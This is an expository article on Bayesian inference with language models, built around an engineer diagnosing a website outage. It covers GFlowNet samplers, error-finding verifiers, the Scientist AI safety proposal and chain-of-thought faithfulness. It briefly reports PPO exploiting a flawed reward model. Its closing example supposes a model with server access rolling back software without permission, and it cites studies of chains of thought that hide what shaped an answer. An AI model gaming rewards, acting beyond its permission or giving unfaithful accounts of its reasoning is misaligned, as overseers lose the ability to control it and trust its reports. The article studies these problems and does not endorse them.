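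A refinement also makes wrong chains less probable, and gives these wrong chains more weight as the model's accuracy rises. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE beat STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful chains. It also beat training on reasoning written by people. Phan and colleagues argue that STaR tends to neglect difficult questions, while TRICE can keep using a chain that succeeded earlier.

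TRICE checks only the answer at the end of a chain. For an old incident caused by an expired certificate, a chain that reached the right answer on the grounds that "sites usually fail at midnight when certificates expire" would count as much as one that reached it from the security warning.

### Filling in the middle of a story

Hu and colleagues' method applies to any missing text Z between a beginning X and an end Y. In one of their examples, X is "The cat was hungry", Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and a suitable Z is "She ate a mouse". The website question has the same form. The site was working at 23:59, browsers showed a warning at midnight, and the engineer wants to know what happened in between.

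The posterior probability of Z is proportional to p(XZY), the probability that the language model assigns to the three parts in order. This is easy to compute for any given Z. Sampling Z from the posterior is harder, because a model that writes from left to right has to choose the first word of Z before it reaches Y.

Hu and colleagues train a sampler with the objective of a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method for drawing objects with probability proportional to a reward. Here the reward R is p(XZY). For a text that could end at point i or continue to a later point j, the training penalty is

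[ln( R(i) · P(i→j) · s(j) / (R(j) · s(i)) )]²,

where s(i) is the probability that the model stops at i and P(i→j) is the probability that it writes the words between i and j. The penalty is zero when the model writes the two finished texts in the same ratio as their rewards. The sum over all possible texts never has to be computed.

Suppose "the certificate expired" has a reward of 0.060, and "the certificate expired because the renewal job failed" has a reward of 0.024. The model should then produce the short text 2.5 times as often as the long text. If it stops after the short text 80% of the time and produces the long text 8% of the time, the ratio is 10, which is four times too high, and the penalty is (ln 4)², or 1.92.

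The hardest test was arithmetic with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so the model had to plan a sequence of steps. The training problems had three or four numbers. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on new problems.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
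| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found sequences that had a high reward but weren't valid calculator calls. The reward came from a language model whose scores didn't reliably separate good reasoning from bad, and maximising the reward exploited that flaw. Matching the whole distribution was less sensitive to the flaw because it didn't concentrate on a few high-scoring texts.

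The method's advantage was smaller on other tasks. In classifying film reviews as subjective or objective, it scored 71.4% with ten labelled examples, against 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning, but with 50 examples it was slightly behind (87.7% against 89.7%). In filling in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories, GPT-4 rated the method's sentences 3.4 on average, against 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning.

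These models are small and old by now, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, a limitation that applies to models of any size. If the language model overestimates how often updates cause security warnings, even a perfect sampler will propose the update as the cause too often.

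The engineer can check how closely the sampler matches its target by comparing importance weights. The sampler generates Z directly, so the probability q(Z | X, Y) of each text is known, and the text's importance weight is p(XZY) / q(Z | X, Y). If the weights are nearly equal, the sampler is close to the posterior on the texts it produces.

### Finding the false steps in a chain

The same idea can also be used to judge reasoning that already exists. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, split a chain into statements and give each one a hidden label, true or false. They then look for the labels that best fit the correct answer. With v for the labels, z for the chain and y* for the correct answer, the score is

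R(v) = p(v, y* | x, z).

A chain with 13 statements has 8,192 possible sets of labels. The search starts from a quick guess, flips one randomly chosen label at a time, and accepts or rejects each change with a Metropolis rule. A flip is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, so the proposal ratio cancels here too.

Suppose we know that an expired certificate caused an old incident, but a chain of thought blamed the update and said "the certificate is valid until June". Labelling that statement false makes the known cause much more probable, so the search should find that label.

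Kim and colleagues tested the search on chains with planted errors. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented creatures and categories, Llama 3 8B labelled 96.4% of the statements correctly with the search. The best of four methods that asked the model directly for the labels, with the correct answer in the prompt, reached 53.6%. On GSM8K the gap was much smaller, 64.6% against 56.8%.

The search needs the correct answer, which the engineer doesn't have for a new incident. Kim and colleagues therefore used the labels from 5,000 searches to train a verifier that is given only the question and the chain. On logic problems longer than those in its training set, a verifier based on Qwen3-8B labelled 95.5% of the statements correctly, compared with 66.5% for the untrained model when it was given both the chain and the answer.

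Kim, Falet and colleagues (ICLR 2026) then reversed every statement that the verifier labelled false and had the model answer again. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the longest problems from 52% to 81%. Making corrections from the untrained model's own labels instead lowered accuracy from 52% to 46%.

These tests suit the method because most of the planted errors were reversed statements, which can be corrected by reversing them again. But learning that "the network failed" is false doesn't tell an engineer what did fail. When Kim and colleagues used the verifier to give feedback in Self-Refine, the gains in reasoning were smaller than the gains in spotting errors.

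The verifier also doesn't sample in proportion to probability, as the GFlowNet does. The acceptance rule becomes steadily stricter during the search, so the training labels come close to the single best-scoring set. Engineers should treat the verifier's output as a judgment of each step, not as a posterior probability.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of both the GFlowNet and the veracity studies, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its main project is Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail.

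The system's central part is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability of y given x and the training data. A second network, the Explainer, serves as an amortised proposal distribution. It only proposes other statements that might help explain the question. The Predictor estimates how probable each one is, and the system averages over them.

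Suppose we ask whether a new certificate will bring the site back. The Explainer proposes the statement "the old certificate had expired", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 68%. The Predictor also gives the new certificate a 95% chance of working if the statement is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Averaging over many sampled truth values gives about 66%. A perfectly consistent Predictor would give the same answer when asked directly, whichever statement the Explainer chose. A real network's answers can differ, and the hope is that combining several easier judgements will be more accurate than making one hard one.

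The design also changes the training data, most of which records what someone claimed. Scientist AI would store an ordinary sentence as "source S stated X", with the date and place of publication. It would reserve the plain form "X" for direct measurements, program outputs, proven statements and hypotheses. Whenever someone claims X, the Explainer has to include the truth of X among the statements it proposes, so the Predictor must estimate whether the claim is true as well as whether someone would make it.

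Suppose a status page shows at 23:00 that the website's certificate is valid. Entering this as a fact would rule out an expired certificate, while entering it as a claim would only make one less likely. If the certificate had a 90% chance of being valid, and the page shows "valid" 99% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it is not, the chance rises to 94%. An engineer can label the lines of an incident report as facts or claims for an ordinary language model, but that model won't have had the training the proposal depends on.

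### What the paper proves and what it assumes

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for such a system but don't present a finished one. They don't provide an algorithm for separating claims from facts. They require a training objective that is lowest exactly at the Bayesian posterior, but leave its implementation open. Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, since that could teach the Predictor to steer events.

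One of their proofs shows that the share of cases with unjustified confidence goes to zero as training continues. With a tolerance of 10%, these are cases where the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% but the true posterior is below 90%, or gives it a probability below 5% but the true posterior is above 10%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will be asked in use, and most of the difficulty is in that assumption.

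The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose errors would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold even after a safety filter. At every stage of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The result's value depends on how strong the argument is that R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

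Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 dangerous misjudgements. If each had a 1% chance and all were independent, the joint probability would be 10^−20,000. They present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, language models repeat the same mistake across samples, and one false belief could cause thousands of matching errors. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

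### Objections to a Bayesian target

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over all statements about the world. Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, and that a system in use should leave a safety margin or decline to answer when its error may be large. This advice is reasonable, but following it requires an estimate of the error, and they leave measuring the uncertainty caused by limited computation to future work.

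A network may also have learned patterns that it can't express in words, such as a certain timing of log entries that precedes a certificate failure. The design requires the Explainer to give its reasons as explicit statements whose probabilities feed into the answer, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. This makes it harder for the Explainer to give reasons that have no bearing on its answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that the design only partly solves the problem, because some internal representations may never appear in the Explainer's statements.

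A third doubt is whether a Bayesian target helps with questions unlike the training data. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor or the true explanation is missing from the set of possible models. The paper assumes that a correct model is in the set and that the same causal mechanisms operate in the past and the future. Bengio and colleagues also expect the meaning of plain factual statements to carry over to subjects where the data contain almost only claims. They argue that one fact can explain many people's claims about it, so a model that represents the fact will fit the data more compactly. That is plausible for a certificate's end date, which many records reflect, but less so for a widely repeated mistake. They describe these as premises to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor treats paraphrases and translations alike.

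The smaller studies are somewhat encouraging. GFlowNet training helped on sums longer than those in the training set, and the veracity verifier worked on longer proofs. But accuracy on the sums still fell from 75.4% to 40.7% when the sums had one extra number, and both studies tested only longer versions of familiar problems.

The Scientist AI paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests of its main assumptions to later work. The veracity study, which has two authors affiliated with LawZero, tests a related idea on existing language models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, initially as a filter that blocks risky actions by other AI systems.

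## Testing whether the sampled posterior can be trusted

The engineer's posterior for the website failure is now 68% for the expired certificate, 28% for the faulty update and 4% for the network. Learning the true cause of this one failure would reveal little about the method, because explanations that deserve 68% are still wrong about a third of the time. The engineer can instead test the procedure that produced the figures. The easiest tests need a few extra calls to the model and no known answers, while the hardest need past incidents with recorded outcomes.

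### Repeat runs and changed prompts

The simplest test is to run the whole procedure again, from drawing the chains to computing the weights. Suppose five runs give the certificate explanation probabilities of 55%, 61%, 68%, 70% and 72%. The mean is 65% and the standard deviation is 7 points, so the engineer shouldn't read much into the difference between 68% and 60%.

A single run doesn't show this spread. Zhang and colleagues built the Verbalized Particle Posterior by extending a single-rule method. When they ran the single-rule method 15 times on the same regression data, its squared error ranged from 1.08 to 48.30. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran reasoning methods and models 30 times each and found that their scores overlapped so much that one run of each could reverse a ranking. An engineer who compares two prompts by running each once may choose the one that scored better by chance.

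Repeating a prompt detects noise but not an error that recurs in every run. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene measurements and asked them to select genes by stated statistical rules. The reference was the correct selection, computed by standard software. On a task with borderline cases, each model returned its own list of 20 genes unchanged in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly. The overlap with the reference (genes in both lists divided by genes in either) was 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude.

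Claude's result may reflect the set-up more than the model. Claude also failed a simple filtering task that the other two got completely right, and in another task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, as if it had not read the table properly. It would still have passed a check of repeatability alone.

Changing the prompt can expose errors that repetition misses. Riasat compared two prompts for ranking the same borderline genes, one putting more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on effect size. Gemini's two lists had an overlap of only 0.08, although each was stable across runs. Riasat concedes that the change of emphasis may have changed the task itself. Claude's lists were identical under both prompts, but an answer that stays the same after rewording can still be wrong.

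Rewording has to preserve the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), twelve models answered school mathematics problems in original and paraphrased form, and each lost 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points of accuracy on the paraphrases. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points and a small Llama model lost 6.4. When strong and weak models lose similar amounts, I suspect some of the paraphrases changed the problem.

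A safer method is to have a person read each rewording before using it.

Some wording in a prompt supplies information without looking like evidence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. Naming the right family of curves in the prompt improved the predictions, and naming a wrong one made them worse, so the description worked like a prior. A remark like "We suspect last night's update" in an incident report would probably act as a prior too. The engineer should delete such remarks, or run the procedure with and without them to see how much the posterior changes.

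### The order of the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whichever piece of evidence comes first, because

P(e₁ | h) · P(e₂ | e₁, h) = P(e₂ | h) · P(e₁ | e₂, h).

The engineer can therefore shuffle the lines of the incident report and rerun the procedure. The timestamps have to stay on the lines because the order of events is evidence.

Lei and Cooper ran this test by revealing the same points in different orders. The language models could end with different predictions, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for inferring curves, ended in the same state each time. The models' confidence fell and then recovered as points arrived, and it fell earlier when the most informative points came first. A contradictory point did the most lasting damage when it came late. The models had to answer without written reasoning, which may have made these problems worse.

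In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured order effects in models that judge biological hypotheses from experimental results. They used decibans, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10 and 1 deciban multiplies them by 1.26. One of the models they trained favoured early evidence by 1.01 decibans, which would be enough to move the certificate from 68% to 73%. Letting a model reason first reduced the bias by about half a deciban.

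They also showed models one supporting and one opposing result, separately and then together. If the results are independent given the hypothesis, their joint effect on the log odds should equal the sum of their separate effects. An untrained Qwen3 model that answered immediately was off by 7.54 decibans, a factor of 5.7 in the odds. After reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, the error was below 1 deciban.

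The order of the questions matters too. Vitali and Banaji found that GPT-4o's median updated estimate was 100% when it stated the likelihoods first and 95% when it stated them last. Rewording the hospital scenario had no detectable effect, so testing only the wording would have missed the problem.

A model that ignores the evidence passes every order test, so the engineer should also delete the security warning and check that the probability of the certificate explanation falls.

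### Effective sample size and the missing explanation

The true cause may be missing from all twenty of the engineer's weighted chains, even though their effective sample size of about 10 looks adequate.

Suppose an attacker was impersonating the site. The model left 2% of its prior for unlisted causes, and all of that 2% could belong to this attack. Browsers nearly always warn visitors about such an attack, so its likelihood is 0.9.

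| Candidate explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior without the attack | Posterior with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 28% | 23% |
| Expired certificate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0600 | 68% | 56% |
| Network failure | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.0038 | 4% | 4% |
| Attack on the site | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 | not listed | 17% |

If an attack appears as an explanation in 1% of the model's chains, the probability that it appears in none of twenty chains is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. The engineer would need about 300 chains for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

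The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, because it is higher when the attack is missing. If one of the twenty chains names the attack, that chain's importance weight is 0.018/0.01 = 1.8, compared with 0.24 for a certificate chain, and the effective sample size falls from about 10 to between 3 and 4. The weighted results also vary widely between samples. The attack gets no weight in most samples of twenty, and about half the total weight when one chain names it. The direct calculation gives the attack 17% once it is on the list, so it is better to use the chains to find causes and the table to compute their probabilities.

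A list requested in a single response, the old incident records and a second model can all add causes that the chains missed. Some causes will still be absent, and the engineer can reserve probability for them in a row called "something else". The row's likelihood is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. With a prior of 2%, its posterior is between 0% and 18%, and the certificate's is between 55% and 68%. With a prior of 5%, taken proportionally from the listed causes, the certificate's range widens to between 43% and 68%. A range is less convenient than a single figure, but it shows how much the causes missing from the list could change the result.

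The probability reserved for unlisted causes should be estimated from past cases. If the procedure's list omitted the true cause in 4 of the 100 old incidents, 4% is a reasonable prior, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Asking the model for this probability is less reliable, since Kadavath and colleagues found that models chose "none of the above" too rarely.

The Good-Turing estimate is a statistical shortcut that takes the share of draws whose explanation appears only once in the sample as the chance that the next draw will be something new. In the engineer's sample, that share is 0 out of 20. Even a perfect estimate would be only 1%, the rate at which the model proposes an attack, while the attack's posterior is 17%.

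### Beliefs that move without new evidence

Bayesians can expect to change their minds, but they can't predict in which direction. Suppose the engineer is about to look up the certificate's end date, which will settle whether it had expired.

- With probability 0.68 the belief rises to 100%, and with probability 0.32 it falls to 0%.
- The expected future belief is 0.68 × 100% + 0.32 × 0% = 68%, the same as the present one.

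This is the martingale property. If pₙ is the belief after n pieces of evidence, then for every k

E[pₙ₊ₖ | the first n pieces] = pₙ.

If an engineer expects their belief to average 80% after the check, they should already hold it at 80%. This property gives a test that doesn't require knowing the true causes. A model's own output contains no new information about the website, so reading it back should not change the model's probabilities on average.

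*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the other 50. The order of the patients carries no information, so the prediction for any one of them should be the same on average whether the model fills it in first or last. If it isn't, the model's own outputs have shifted its predictions without adding any evidence about the patients. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

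The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 results from a biased coin and had it generate either 25 or 100 more. They then checked whether the average result changed along the sequence by more than it would for a proper Bayesian model. Most models passed on the short sequences, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common on the long sequences. All but one model clearly failed the main test on numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

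A further test measured how a model's uncertainty about the coin changed with more observations. Four times as many observations should roughly halve the spread of its belief, but the spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few results.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. But their tests require the model to generate random results, which language models do badly even when they represent the probabilities correctly. Some of the failures may therefore come from inaccurate sampling rather than incorrect probabilities.

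Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoid most of this difficulty by reading the probabilities directly. They had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, with all earlier answers in the context. Before each answer, they recorded the probability of every option. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

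Adding seed answers to the prompt reduced the drift. The model gave these answers to the plain question in separate calls, so they are a small sample that reflects its uncertainty. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift further by also training the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones.

Settling is necessary for coherence, but a settled answer can still be wrong. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy was 78.0% when it answered directly. When the researchers averaged its answers over long sequences without seed answers, accuracy was only 50.0%. Adding five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78.0%, but the calibration error was 0.20, compared with 0.11 for direct answers. On another set of questions, seed answers reduced the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.13.

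Other kinds of coherence have the same weakness. Filbry and colleagues found fewer contradictions when they asked related questions in one conversation. Lei and Cooper found that predictions made in a single response were more consistent with each other than separate ones, but matched the observed points less closely. Part of this consistency came from the model matching its own earlier output. An engineer who asks for all the priors in one prompt gets numbers that add up, but still has to check them against the incident records.

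### Reasoning that entrenches the first guess

The martingale property also applies to a chain of thought. If a model favors the update in its first sentence, the reasoning that follows should sometimes strengthen that view and sometimes weaken it, and nobody should be able to predict which from the first sentence alone.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a regression. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and rates the belief it expresses from 0 to 1 at each step. The researchers then fit

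(later belief − earlier belief) = M · (earlier belief) + constant + error.

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a claim that starts at 90% gains 4 percentage points more per reasoning step than one that starts at 50%.

The tests covered GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, each with three system prompts. With a chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept scientific papers and 0.103 for debatable opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from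 zero. A prompt that asked for critical thinking barely helped, lowering the average from 0.075 with no prompt to 0.072.

Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive scores. If the rater overestimates the earlier belief, the measured change comes out too low, which pushes the slope down. It is harder to rule out that the opening sentence understates the model's confidence, which is fully expressed only at the end. That would still violate the martingale property, but the fault would be in the opening sentence.

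The link with accuracy helps decide between these readings. On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a score of zero, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than 0.25, which is what always stating 50% would get, and at 0.04 it was worse. This suggests that the added confidence is often unwarranted, although the evidence is a correlation across set-ups and the differences are small. The study did not establish the same link for paper decisions, where the acceptance verdicts are themselves noisy. The one model it included that was trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1, had positive scores in every chain-of-thought test, but the study did not examine such models systematically.

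The engineer can run the regression on old incidents without knowing their causes, by asking the model for the probability of one named cause before and after it reasons. A slope near zero rules out this form of entrenchment, but the model could still start with a wrong belief and keep it.

### Problems with a known posterior

When a problem is designed so that Bayes' rule can solve it exactly, a program can compute the correct posterior and compare it with the model's. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one.

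Suppose button A has shown red three times and button B green once. The likelihood of these results is 0.9³ × 0.5 = 0.365 if A is biased, 0.5³ × 0.1 = 0.013 if B is, and 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.063 if either of the other two buttons is. With equal priors, the posterior probability is 73% for A, 2% for B and 12% for each of the other two.

The game separately measures how well a player integrates evidence and how well it gathers it. To measure integration, the researchers keep the player's button presses but use Bayes' rule to make the final choice. Any improvement is what the player lost by weighing the evidence badly. To measure gathering, they compare this corrected player with a near-optimal player that chooses its own button presses. The near-optimal player learned its strategy by reinforcement learning, because nobody has an exact solution for the best sequence of presses.

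People found the biased button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best model. The top quarter of participants did about 7 points better. Longer reasoning mainly helped models integrate evidence, and some reasoning models matched or beat people at this. It helped models much less with gathering evidence, and skilled people were still clearly better at that. An engineer might therefore trust a model to weigh the evidence in a finished incident report, but not to decide which log to open next.

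The button game is far simpler than a diagnosis. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) generate richer problems automatically. A language model writes a short scenario, such as a series of team matches with incomplete results, and translates it into a probabilistic program. The program specifies how hidden factors like skill and fatigue produce the results. Software runs it to compute the posterior for questions such as how one player ranks among 100. The researchers made nearly 15,000 scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects.

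Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were further from the computed posteriors than those of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model. Training Llama on the posteriors brought its answers closer to them, even on types of scenario it had not seen. Its calibration error on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Training on the whole distribution worked better than training on only its average.

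The comparison with Gemini needs care because the reference answers are only as accurate as the programs that produce them. In one published scenario, a doubles pair narrowly loses a late match in strong wind, after playing in the heat. The program gives them a 0% chance of winning a rematch comfortably in calm, cool weather. A model that answered 20% would count as wrong, though 20% seems more sensible. The researchers compared some programs with existing ones and with human judgements, and they acknowledge that the programs need stronger checks.

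The engineer can build a small version by simulating failures at chosen rates, for example 50% from updates, 10% from certificates and 38% from networks, with known chances of a security warning. Stating those rates in the prompt tests whether the procedure combines them correctly, but not whether they match the real website's rates.

### Predicting evidence that the model has not seen

Every old incident contains facts that the engineer can hide. The procedure produces a posterior from the rest of the report and then predicts the hidden fact, by averaging its probability over the causes:

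P(hidden fact | evidence) = Σ P(h | evidence) · P(hidden fact | h, evidence), with the sum over all causes h.

Suppose the engineer hides the line "restoring the previous software version did not help". The line has a 20% chance of being true if an update was at fault, 98% if the certificate had expired and 95% if the network failed. Its probability is 76% under the posterior and 51% under the original shares of the twenty chains. The line is true, so the posterior predicted it better. One prediction proves little, but comparing Brier scores over a hundred incidents is fair. If a hidden fact is improbable under every listed cause, the list may be missing a cause.

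Igoe and colleagues applied this test to biology with EDB-Bio, a benchmark of 96,000 hypotheses about the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and genetic links to human traits. A model sees up to 16 related results and predicts whether a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses are supported, and always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

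Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were no better than that constant guess. Their probabilities were generally too low. The benchmark's even split may partly explain this, since a prior below 50% would be reasonable for proposed effects in general. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved calibration but worsened the ranking.

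The even split can't explain why models overreact to new results. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with the change in how often the hypothesis proved right, among cases with similar starting beliefs. A slope of 1 means that the updates are the right size, and a slope of 0.5 means that they are twice as large as they should be on the log-odds scale. The slope was 0.13 for untrained Qwen3 when it answered immediately, 0.89 for the best trained model, and in between for Claude and GPT. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that models also overreact to their own first impressions.

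Training on the task reduced the Brier score to 0.177 and raised the AUROC to 0.82. When the researchers trained a model on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. A good result on biology is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on websites.

They also let models choose which experiment to reveal first. The best prompted model's choice gained 0.062 bits of information, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. When software chose, using the trained model's probabilities to calculate the expected gain from each experiment, the choice gained 0.155 bits. The trained model did no better than the others when it chose the experiment itself. This agrees with the button game result and is a good reason to let software pick the next check.

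Held-out prediction can't distinguish between two causes that predict the same facts. If an expired certificate and a wrongly installed one would both produce every line in the report, predicting hidden lines from that report won't show which occurred.

### A checklist for the engineer

1. Run the whole procedure five times. If the leading cause changes, draw more chains before going further.
2. Reword the prompt three times, with a person checking that the meaning is the same, and shuffle any list of causes. Look for shifts larger than the spread between ordinary runs.
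3. Shuffle the lines of evidence but keep their timestamps. Then delete the most important line and confirm that the posterior moves.
4. Compute the effective sample size. If it is below about a quarter of the number of chains, draw more or change the prompt that proposes causes.
5. Add a row for "something else", with a prior taken from old incidents, and report the range it implies for each listed cause.
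6. Check that the probabilities of competing causes add up to 100%, and that beliefs before reasoning do not predict the direction in which reasoning moves them.
7. Simulate incidents with known rates and compare the procedure's answers with the exact posterior.
8. Hide one outcome in each old incident and score the predictions. If they are no better than the overall frequency of that outcome, do not use the posterior as a probability, however well it did on the other tests.

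## Explaining the model's own behaviour

A model's own actions may also need explaining. Suppose the engineer lets the model act on the server. The next time the site fails, the model rolls the software back to the previous version without asking anyone. Its chain of thought contains the sentence "Visitors can't reach the site, so every minute counts", and the engineer wants to know whether urgency is really why it acted.

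A chain of thought can correctly explain why the website failed without explaining why the model gave its answer. If the prompt includes the remark "We suspect last night's update", the model may name the update as the cause because of that remark and then write a chain that cites the server logs as evidence. If the update was at fault, the chain explains the failure well but not the model's answer, because the model would have named the update whatever the logs contained. A chain is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Incident records can't show whether a chain is faithful, because they describe only the website.

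### What faithfulness requires

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful chain. Each step must be causally relevant, so that changing it could change the answer. The answer must depend on the written steps and not on something unwritten. The chain must be complete, which means it includes every critical factor but not necessarily every internal computation. It must also be sound, which means its steps follow valid reasoning. They admit that soundness is not a strict requirement, and it is probably better left out, because a chain can accurately describe invalid reasoning.

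Much of the evidence against faithfulness comes from tests that use hints. Researchers add something like "the answer is C" to a question and look for cases where the model switches to C. In 2025 tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what two numbers of that size add up to. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The design of Scientist AI's Explainer would force its written reasons to feed into the answer, but nothing in an ordinary model does this.

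Many researchers still assume that chains of thought show how the model computes its answer. In a sample of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They gave three small models several kinds of hints. By the usual test, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful. They then drew many chains per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this happened close to 90% of the time for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains,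 but less than 50% of the time for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, drawing more chains made little difference.

The 90% figure offers limited reassurance, because most individual chains could still omit the hint. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of sixteen chains would mention it about 90% of the time, but an engineer who read only one chain would usually see no mention of it.

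A further experiment supports their view better. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that a model had written with the professor's hint in its prompt and put them into prompts without the hint. The chains alone raised the probability of the hinted answer, although they were chosen for not mentioning the hint. The model that checked for mentions missed more than two-thirds of them, so some of these chains may have mentioned it. If the result holds, a chain can help produce an answer without stating why the reasoning went that way.

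The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and accept that on hard tasks the written steps may be part of the computation. They object to treating a chain as an explanation without further tests.

### Resampling from a sentence

A single chain of thought is weak evidence about what caused the model's behaviour because it doesn't show what the model would have done if a sentence in the chain had been different. Resampling provides that comparison. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) adds that even a chain with every step correct may be a justification written after the fact.

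1. Cut the chain just before the sentence in question.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times, writing its own next sentence each time.
3. Put the original sentence back and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Compare how often each outcome occurs.

Here are invented counts for the sentence about urgency.

| Continuations | Runs | Rollbacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 80% |
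| Sentence removed, all runs | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Sentence removed, next sentence has a different meaning | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Sentence removed, urgency never comes up | 15 | 6 | 40% |

Removing the sentence about urgency usually didn't remove the idea. In 60 of the 100 runs the model immediately wrote another sentence about urgency, and in 25 others urgency came up later. Only 6 of the remaining 15 runs ended in a rollback, so the overall difference of 6 points, with a standard error of 6 points, may understate the idea's effect.

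In those 15 runs, the model may have left out urgency because it was already going to ask for permission. The omission would then be a result of the decision and not a cause.

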